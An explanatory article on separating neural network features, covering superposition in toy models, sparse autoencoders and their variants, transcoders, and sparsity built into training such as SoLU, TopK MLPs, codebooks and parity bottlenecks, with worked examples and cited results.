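# Sparse autoencoders and sparse training: two ways to separate the features inside neural networks

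## Features, superposition and what a true feature basis would be

Sparse autoencoders and sparse training are two methods for separating a neural network's internal activity into pieces that a person can understand one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers fit to a network that has already been trained, while sparse training changes how the network itself is trained. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and both are needed because a network's neurons often do not correspond to anything a person could name.

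A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that input. The activations at one place in the network, written as a list, form an activation vector. A list of *d* numbers can also be seen as an arrow in *d*-dimensional space, so researchers speak of directions in activation space. This space is a plane when there are two neurons, and it has thousands of dimensions in a large language model.

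Training sets a network's weights by lowering the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. An algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Nobody decides during training what a particular neuron should respond to. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) remark that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

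Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running activation vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer updates this vector with two kinds of component. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons, processes each token separately. Each component computes its output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. A later layer can use what an earlier layer added if its weights align with the direction of that addition.

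Researchers often use ablation to test whether part of a network matters. They set that part to zero or to its average value, run the network again on the same input, and see how the output changes.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons that respond to only one property of the input, called monosemantic neurons, are easy to interpret. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, many neurons in the early layers respond to curves and little else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties, such as legal citations and the names of rivers. An observer learns little from seeing that it is active, and ablating it disrupts the network's handling of several properties at once. Its weights are also hard to interpret, because understanding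 a connection between two neurons requires understanding both neurons.

A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. In word embeddings (the vectors that stand for individual words), the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", so something like gender corresponds to a direction that isn't aligned with any single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues generalise from cases like this by giving each feature *i* a direction Wᵢ. When features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. There is no reason to look at individual coordinates in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing what the network computes. In an MLP, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

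According to the superposition hypothesis, features often fail to line up with neurons because a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. If a network used these directions, it could have more features than neurons, and some neurons would have to take part in several features. The features would also interfere with each other, so when one is active, others that overlap with it would look slightly active too.

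Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to check whether training produces such an arrangement. Its input is a list *x* of *n* artificial features, each zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* dimensions, h = Wx, and then reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a list of biases. The loss is the squared error, weighted more heavily for features the researchers chose to treat as important.

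With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the trained network represents depends on how rare they are. When all five are always present, it represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it represents all five, and their arrows form a pentagon.

### Five features in a plane

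In the regular pentagon, five features are represented by arrows of length 1, with 72° between neighbours. A later layer reads off a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's arrow. For two arrows of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for 72° and −0.809 for 144°. So when feature 1 alone is active at full strength, its reading is correctly 1, but the readings for its two neighbours are 0.309 and those for the other two features are −0.809, although none of these four features is present.

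| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first row is easy to repair. The ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero without changing the positive ones. A bias of −0.309 then removes the two false positives but lowers the correct reading to 0.691, and multiplying by 1.447 brings it back to 1. The repair is imperfect, since a feature at half strength now comes out at 0.276 instead of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks do something close to this, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer arrows to make up for it.

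Two features are harder to read when they are active at once. If they are neighbours, as in the second row, the repaired readings are too high (1.447 each) but identify the right two features. In the third row the method fails. Features 1 and 3 largely cancel, the bias reduces what remains of both to zero, and the only nonzero reading is for feature 2, which is absent.

Whether this is tolerable depends on how often it happens. Suppose each of the five features is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then 77% of inputs contain none of them, 20% contain exactly one, and 2.3% contain two or more. Only half of the possible pairs are neighbours, so two neighbours appear together even less often. If each feature were present on half of inputs, 81% of inputs would contain two or more and the scheme would be useless. When features are rare, the network can represent five of them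 in two dimensions with only occasional errors.

The same trade shows up in the mathematics of the loss. For inputs with a single feature at full strength, and all features equally important, the loss is

Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the interference. Without the ReLU, every overlap between two arrows would increase the loss, whatever its sign. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear network therefore never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, and with a negative bias, small positive ones add nothing either. Inputs with several active features introduce further terms, but these inputs become so rare as S approaches 1 that the terms add little to the loss.

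*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, shows that their arrows can stay at right angles until the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Beyond that point the arrows have to overlap, and the network may still leave some features out. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the off-diagonal part of WᵀW, the table of all pairwise overlaps, as small when the network compresses only a little and large when it compresses hard. For the pentagon, each row of that table holds one 1, two entries of 0.309 and two of −0.809.

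It is less clear how much of this carries over to real networks. A second experiment by Elhage and colleagues gives some reason to think that part of it does. In it, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Every neuron was monosemantic when the features were common, and highly polysemantic when each feature was present on only one input in a thousand. At frequencies in between, the network had both kinds of neuron, as real networks do. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the paper's basic results. But a small network may show the same mix of neurons as a large one for a different reason, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even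 though there were enough neurons to give each feature its own. Polysemantic neurons are therefore fairly weak evidence for superposition.

If superposition does occur, it complicates the weights as well as the activations. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe the resulting "interference weights" as a central obstacle for anyone who wants to get from explaining a network's behaviour on one example to explaining its circuits in general. (A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one task.)

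### Three meanings of "feature"

The discussion so far has used "feature" without defining it. In the toy network, the features are known because the researchers built them into the data. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without committing to any. The first, any function of the input, would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. The second, a property people can understand, would exclude anything a protein-folding network may have learned that chemists have not discovered. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but they admit that it is slightly circular.

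Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* that researchers use the word "feature" in at least three ways. Representational features are the directions that a tool such as a sparse autoencoder returns. Computational features are the active components that the network's later computation causally depends on. Conceptual features are properties of the data itself, such as being a noun or relating to a scientist.

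Something can easily be a feature in one sense but not in another. Suppose two properties of the data always occur together and the network has room for only one direction. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy network then represents the sum of the two and drops the difference. The data contain two conceptual features, but the network computes with only one. Or suppose a tool finds a direction in the residual stream that is active on every noun. This representational feature matches a conceptual one well, but the network might never use it.

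Mack and colleagues think that much of the field overlooks this gap. Finding directions that match human concepts does not show that the network computes with them, because the directions could instead reflect the input text or the biases of the tool that found them. Mack and colleagues build a sparse set of directions into the network, so that later layers can act only on what passes through it. This makes the directions features in the computational sense by design, but whether they also match human concepts has to be tested by experiment.

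### What a true feature basis would have to be

A true feature basis would be a set of features that passes four tests. (The word "basis" is loose here. In linear algebra a basis has exactly as many vectors as the space has dimensions, and under superposition there are more.)

A true feature basis would have to be unique, meaning that the data and the method together should determine one answer, apart from the order and scale of the features. This property is called identifiability. The pentagon shows that it can fail even when the directions are known, which they aren't in a real network. Features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same activation vector as feature 2 at strength 0.618, so you can't tell from the vector alone which description is right. Choosing the description with fewer active features gives feature 2, which is usually correct if features are rare but wrong whenever 1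 and 3 occurred together.

The network would also have to use these features, as the computational sense above requires. Barez and colleagues list three relevant checks. Removing a feature should remove the corresponding concept from the network's responses, activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour, and the effect should match only that concept.

Each feature would have to be meaningful by itself, so that a person could say what it represents without knowing what the other features are doing. This requirement can conflict with the previous one, because a network may rely on a regularity that nobody has a word for. An accurate list of the features it uses would then include one that people cannot interpret.

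The set would also have to be complete. Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature mainly for safety reasons. Arguing that a network will never deliberately deceive anyone requires looking at all of its features, because a set that accounts for nearly all of the activity could still lack a feature involved in deception.

The toy network passes all four tests, more or less by construction. In the web edition of their paper, Elhage and colleagues call the sparse structure the "ground truth" of that model. We have no such ground truth for a language model, and there may not be one. The four tests assume that activations are sums of separate directions, and Barez and colleagues collect a fair number of counterexamples, including representations that follow curved surfaces and features spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards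 or away from refusing a request may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

Granularity is perhaps the deeper problem. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues give an example in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026): a "scientist" feature splits, in a larger sparse autoencoder, into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Neither set of features is wrong. Greenspan and colleagues do not expect there to be a single canonical way to order a network's information from coarse to fine. If they are right, a set of features could at best be unique for a chosen level of detail, which would be weaker than a true feature basis but still useful.

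### The two methods

Elhage and colleagues named both routes in 2022. One leaves the network as it is and looks for the overlapping directions afterwards. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary. Each unit of the autoencoder, with its direction and its activation, is called a latent. This route preserves the network's performance, but also any superposition that arose in training, and somebody has to guess how many features to look for. The other route is to train the network under a constraint that keeps most of its activations or weights at zero, so that superposition has less room to arise. Constraining activations means that few units are active on any one input, while constraining weights means that few connections exist. The features are then part of the network's computation from the start,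 but the network performs worse for its size or takes more computing power to train. The two routes can also be combined, since it should be easier for an autoencoder to separate the features of a network with less superposition.

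## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features from a trained network

Researchers were describing data as sums of a few learned directions well before anyone tried it on language models. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to work on sparse coding that Olshausen and Field published in 1996. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, by Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), researchers moved from studying single neurons to training SAEs in late 2023. Two prominent papers from that year used the simplest version of the method: *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable features in language models*, by Cunningham and colleagues, and *Towards monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who worked on a one-layer transformer.

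### From activation vector to latents and back

A sparse autoencoder is trained on a large collection of activation vectors. To collect them, researchers pick one place in the network, run the network on ordinary text, and record the vector at that place for every token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, which the OpenAI team expected to contain many features without being too specialised in predicting the next token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where the Anthropic team expected to find abstract features.

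An SAE has two layers of its own. The encoder turns an activation vector x, a list of *d* numbers, into a much longer list z of *n* latent activations:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Each row of the matrix E belongs to one latent. The encoder takes the dot product of x with that row and adds the latent's bias, which gives the latent's pre-activation, and then applies the ReLU. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

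x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

Since *n* is larger than *d*, an SAE could copy x perfectly by using a great many latents at once, and nobody would learn anything from it. The loss therefore has a second term besides the reconstruction error:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The sum in brackets is the L1 penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Training adjusts E, b, the directions and c to lower the average loss over all the recorded vectors. Training uses no feature labels, so a person or another language model works out afterwards what a latent might represent by looking at the text on which it is active.

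Halving the encoder's weights and biases and doubling every dᵢ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. To keep this rescaling from lowering the penalty, Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every dᵢ at 1, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its dᵢ.

### One vector, encoded and decoded

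The pentagon from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that an SAE with five latents has found the five arrows, and that each latent's encoder row equals its direction. The input is x = (1, 0), which is feature 1 at full strength.

With no biases, the pre-activations equal the readings found there, so the ReLU leaves latent 1 active at 1 and its two neighbours at 0.309. The decoder computes

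1 × (1, 0) + 0.309 × (0.309, 0.951) + 0.309 × (0.309, −0.951) = (1.191, 0)

The squared error is 0.036 and the activations add up to 1.618. The reconstruction is decent, but two of the three active latents stand for features that are absent.

The earlier fix, a bias of −0.309, turns those two latents off but changes the reconstruction to (0.691, 0). The squared error rises to 0.095, and the activations add up to 0.691. If λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.198 without the bias and 0.165 with it. Training would therefore move towards the version with the bias, which activates only the right latent but activates it too weakly.

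### Shrunken activations

The L1 penalty, like the bias, makes activations too low, even when a latent's direction matches the feature's exactly. Suppose a single latent with activation *a* represents a feature of strength *s* in this way. The loss is (s − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = s − λ/2, so the activation is λ/2 below the true strength.

Gao and colleagues looked for this effect in trained SAEs. They kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, these activations tended to be higher than the encoder's.

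Their remedy was TopK, an activation function that Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. It keeps the *k* largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so the penalty is unnecessary and the loss is just the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found no systematic shrinkage in these SAEs. TopK also lets researchers set the number of active latents per token (the SAE's L0) directly, instead of finding it by trying different values of λ. The drawback is that every token gets exactly *k* latents, however much or little there is to represent, which Gao and colleagues call likely suboptimal.

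*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) lets the number of active latents vary. Its JumpReLU function gives each latent its own threshold θ, sets pre-activations below θ to zero, and leaves those above θ unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, however strongly they are active. In the single-latent case, the loss is *s*² if the latent is off and λ if it is on at full strength, so the best choice is to turn it on at full strength whenever *s* exceeds √λ.

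This penalty is hard to train with because a tiny change in θ usually leaves it unchanged for a given input, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. The penalty's average over many inputs does change smoothly, because raising θ slightly turns the latent off for inputs whose pre-activations were just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ.

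The pentagon shows how these functions differ. Each row below gives the strength the decoder reconstructs when only feature 1 is present.

| Encoder | Active latents | True strength 1 | True strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 3 | 1.191 | 0.595 |
| ReLU, bias −0.309 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 |
| ReLU, bias −0.309, activations multiplied by 1.447 | 1 | 1 | 0.276 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
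| JumpReLU with θ = 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a ReLU, the bias controls both whether a latent is active and how strongly. TopK and JumpReLU control the two separately, but they still make mistakes. TopK with k = 1 drops a feature whenever two are present, and this JumpReLU encoder misses any feature weaker than 0.35.

On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, at the same sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK and better than Gated SAEs, an earlier fix that computes the on-off decision and the strength separately. JumpReLU and TopK both produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such frequent activity is hard to reconcile with the idea of a rare, specific feature, but these latents made up less than 0.06% of the total in an SAE with 131,000 latents.

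### Dead latents and split features

Some latents stop being active on any input. The reconstruction error then no longer depends on them, so training no longer changes them and they stay dead. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They found that 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

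Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. To reduce this, they initialized each latent's encoder row as a copy of its direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations, only 7% were dead.

Neither change helps with splitting, as in the "scientist" example from the previous section. A sparsity penalty encourages splitting because it favors using fewer active latents. The autoencoder could represent a sentence about Einstein with two latents, one for "scientist" and one for what is particular to Einstein, but a single latent whose direction is the sum of the two gives the same reconstruction. A larger dictionary has room for more of these combined latents. The general latent may then disappear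 or, in feature absorption, stay inactive on inputs that a specific latent already covers.

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from nested Russian dolls, make it costly to do without general latents. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the method, researchers choose a series of increasing dictionary sizes, and for each size *m* the SAE must reconstruct the input from its first *m* latents alone. In the notation used above, and following the formula in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), each of these partial reconstructions is

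x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

and the loss includes the error of every one. If the smallest dictionary has a thousand latents, it can't spend one on each scientist, but a latent for scientists in general may well be worth having. Specific latents can then appear further down the list without replacing it. This does not settle which features are the right ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nesting gives no guarantee that the same useful features will turn up in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

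### Scale, public suites and cost

Work on a one-layer model had left open whether SAEs could be trained on a production model, and the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 showed that they could. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent from Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including pictures of it, although they trained the SAE only on text. However, each effort covered only one layer of a model whose weights outsiders could not obtain.

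Public releases have since covered more models and layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In each layer, the SAEs cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Most use JumpReLU, and according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training also included a version of the Matryoshka loss. Google DeepMind (2025) said that, to its knowledge, this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) followed with TopK SAEs for all layers of seven models in Alibaba's Qwen family. Wider dictionaries still tend to cover only a few layers. Those in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), for example, cover three layers of a single Qwen model.

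| Work | Network | Places covered | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | one late layer | up to 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | every layer, three places in each | 16,000 and 262,000; up to 1 million at four depths |
| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen models | every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |
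| *SAE Interprets MoE* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | three layers | 1 million |

The resources needed to train SAEs explain the trade between their width and the number of layers they cover. *SAE Interprets MoE* trained each SAE on about 3.2 billion tokens. The activation vectors have 2,048 numbers, so an SAE with 1,048,576 latents has about 4.3 billion weights in its encoder and decoder. SAEs of that width for all 48 layers would need about 206 billion weights, roughly seven times as many as the language model has.

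The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before an SAE stopped improving grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Doubling the latents therefore multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 and the total computation by about 3. They don't expect the trend to continue indefinitely, because each latent would end up with almost no data to learn from. Training SAEs can also require a lot of storage. Google DeepMind had to store about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2.

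### What the reconstruction leaves out

The usual measure of an SAE's error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation vector. A value of 0 means a perfect copy, and 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the average. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs left at most 35% of the variance unexplained, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average.

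*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this measure for 44 released SAEs. Three of them, from the first Gemma Scope (2024), cover the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. One with 16,000 latents left 22.6% of the variance unexplained with an average of 38 latents active, and another with 16,000 left 18.6% with 76 active. The third, with 64,000 latents, left 12.1% with 118 active. The error also varies with depth. *SAE Interprets MoE* found middle layers harder to reconstruct than early or late ones, and Templeton and colleagues looked for abstract features in the middle of the network.

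Larger dictionaries reduce the error, though perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results that predicts the error from the number of latents *n* and the number active *k*:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term does not contain *n*, so adding latents can't reduce it. For k = 128, the formula gives an error of about 28% with 1 million latents and 23% with 16 million, and the second term alone comes to 18%. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need this term, but it substantially improved the fit. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that sums of sparse directions capture poorly.

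It would be wrong to read this floor as a law of nature, since the formula only summarises the sizes they tried.

Gao and colleagues also note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent, by having a separate latent for each possible vector. Such an SAE would explain nothing, so low reconstruction error alone can't be the goal.

Some of what an SAE misses is probably ordinary features that its dictionary had no room for. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary has to be before a latent for it appears. McDougall and colleagues list measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem. The unexplained fraction doesn't show how much the errors matter, because it treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not the network's later layers depend on them. When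 Gao and colleagues substituted their largest SAE's reconstruction into GPT-4, GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the computation.

### Transcoders

Even a perfect SAE would describe only what is present at one place in the network. To explain how an earlier latent affects a later one, researchers have to trace its effect through the MLP between them, where one latent's direction typically involves a very large number of neurons. Which of those neurons respond depends on the rest of the input, so the strength of the connection between the two latents varies between inputs.

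For example, an experiment on one sentence might show that a latent for Polish surnames helps activate a later latent. It would not show whether English surnames do the same, or whether Polish surnames have this effect in other sentences (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It receives the MLP's input x and learns to produce the MLP's output, with the loss

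‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. In effect it is a much wider MLP with few active neurons, and researchers can put it in the place of the original. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, latent *i* in one layer then contributes directly to the pre-activation of latent *j* in a later layer by the amount

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where eⱼ is the later latent's encoder row. Only zᵢ depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.4, an activation of 2 adds 0.8 in any sentence. Researchers can therefore list a latent's possible direct causes from the weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a latent in GPT-2 small by comparing its encoder row with the starting vector of every token. The tokens that scored highest included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a latent for Polish and similar surnames. Effects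 that pass through attention are less tidy, because how much attention one token pays to another still depends on the input.

This convenience depends on the transcoder being a fair substitute for the MLP. A transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output, but it could reach that output by different steps. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did about as well as SAEs or better on sparsity, on preserving the model's predictions, and in a small blind rating of their latents. These results support using transcoders, but they do not show that the MLP itself works with the same units.

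One later version, the skip transcoder, adds a learned linear map from input to output, so its latents don't have to represent the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. Another, the cross-layer transcoder, takes in MLP inputs and learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). One latent can then represent a feature that separate transcoders would have repeated in every layer. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on a prediction. They are large, since the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and Gemma Scope 2 includes them only for the two smallest models. Ordinary transcoders are more widely available. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses public sets for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of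 Qwen 3.

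## How a network is trained to be sparse

Sparse training can limit a network's activations or its weights. It can also divide part of the network into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

Sparse activations and sparse weights make different things easier to interpret. Suppose a layer has 8,192 neurons and only 8 are active on a given token. The layer's state can be described briefly, but each of those 8 neurons may still take input from every coordinate of the residual stream, so explaining why a neuron became active can be as hard as ever. If most weights are zero instead, a neuron's activation has few possible causes, although many neurons may be active at once.

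### Softmax linear units

An early design changed only the function that each neuron applies. Many transformers use the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a GELU, a neuron's activation depends only on that neuron's own input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

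SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

The fraction is neuron *i*'s share of a fixed total of 1. Because of the exponentials, nearly all of that total goes to the neurons with the largest inputs.

| Input to four neurons | Output |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

The first two inputs are both arrows of length 4. The one along a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, while the one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its length. This difference pushes training toward giving a feature its own neuron.

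With no other change, SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a network can represent fewer features when it can no longer share neurons among them.

Elhage and colleagues found that an extra LayerNorm after the SoLU removed the performance penalty. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a vector's entries and divides them by their standard deviation, so multiplying the whole vector by a constant doesn't change the result. The denominator in the SoLU formula is the same for every neuron, so it cancels, and the network behaves as if the function were x × exp(x). A feature that the SoLU had shrunk because it was spread over many neurons can then regain its size. They suspect that this is part of why performance recovered,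 and that some superposition survives in activations too small for a person to notice. The SoLU may therefore make some features easier to find while hiding others.

### A fixed number of active neurons

A SoLU makes most activations small, but it sets none of them exactly to zero. A stricter design applies the TopK function from sparse autoencoders inside the network itself. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models in which each MLP computes

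MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Only the K most active neurons in each layer contribute to the output. The most closely studied model has five layers, a residual stream with 256 dimensions, and 8,192 neurons per MLP, of which 8 are active on each token. The training text was TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

To see what the limit costs, they trained 35 models with different widths and values of K, including some with no limit. If M is the number of neurons divided by the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, the final loss was close to

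L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises this loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Korznikov and colleagues take this small increase as a sign that larger models could also be very sparse. However, the evidence is limited to five-layer models of children's stories, and widening the MLP leaves more neurons dead. With K at 8, the share of dead neurons rose from 3.5% to 22.9% when they doubled M from 32 to 64, even though they reinitialised rarely active neurons every 1,000 steps.

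The design also saves less computation than it seems to, because the network must compute the activations of all 8,192 neurons to find the 8 most active. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per MLP reached the same loss, and the first half of the sparse MLP takes four times as much arithmetic as that model's whole MLP.

### Codebooks

An active neuron in the Sparse Transformer still has a strength, whereas a codebook feature is either on or off. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) puts a bottleneck on the output of each attention head or MLP, just before the network adds that output to the residual stream. The bottleneck holds a large set of learned vectors, called codes. It finds the *k* codes with the highest cosine similarity to the incoming activation vector and passes on their sum in place of that vector.

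If the codes are the five arrows of the pentagon and *k* is 1, the vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (3, 0.4) all come out as (1, 0), because the first arrow is the closest to each in direction. A code is either on or off, so to pass on how strongly a feature is present, a network has to use different codes for different strengths.

The researchers start from a finished model and continue training it with the bottlenecks in place, which takes less computation than training from scratch. Each code is either chosen or not, so the choice has no gradient, and training adjusts only the chosen codes. The main loss is the usual next-token prediction loss. A second term keeps the chosen codes close to the vector they replace. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so without this term the codes could grow without limit.

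Tamkin and colleagues also tried keeping the model's own weights fixed and training only the codes to reconstruct its activations, much as one trains a sparse autoencoder. The model performed significantly worse. The network therefore has to change to work through such a narrow bottleneck, so the codes describe the altered network and not necessarily the original.

They tested a model with 410 million parameters (weights and biases) on Wikipedia articles.

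| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no bottleneck | 2.41 |
| 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 |
| 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 |
| 100 codes per MLP | 3.03 |
| 160 million parameters, no bottleneck | 2.72 |

With 8 codes per head, the larger model is slightly worse than an unconstrained model less than half its size.

### The parity bottleneck

A wide learned dictionary at every layer takes up a lot of memory. Mack and colleagues work with a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Adding an ordinary TopK bottleneck with about 32,000 features to each layer would bring the total to 4.5 billion parameters.

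Their solution, the parity bottleneck, uses fixed directions instead of learning them. They propose that any set of nearly perpendicular directions would work, because the rest of the network can learn to place its features on whatever directions it has. If so, researchers can choose directions that require little computation.

Each feature has a number, written in binary, and each coordinate of its direction is either +1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the dimension of the residual stream. To find the sign, the bottleneck checks a fixed selection of the number's bits. An even count of ones gives a plus and an odd count gives a minus. (Whether a count is even or odd is its parity, hence the name.) With four dimensions and two-bit numbers, the four coordinates could check no bits, the last bit, the first bit, and both bits:

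| Feature | Bits | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | + + + + |
| 1 | 01 | + − + − |
| 2 | 10 | + + − − |
| 3 | 11 | + − − + |

Any two of these rows agree in two places and differ in two, so their dot product is zero.

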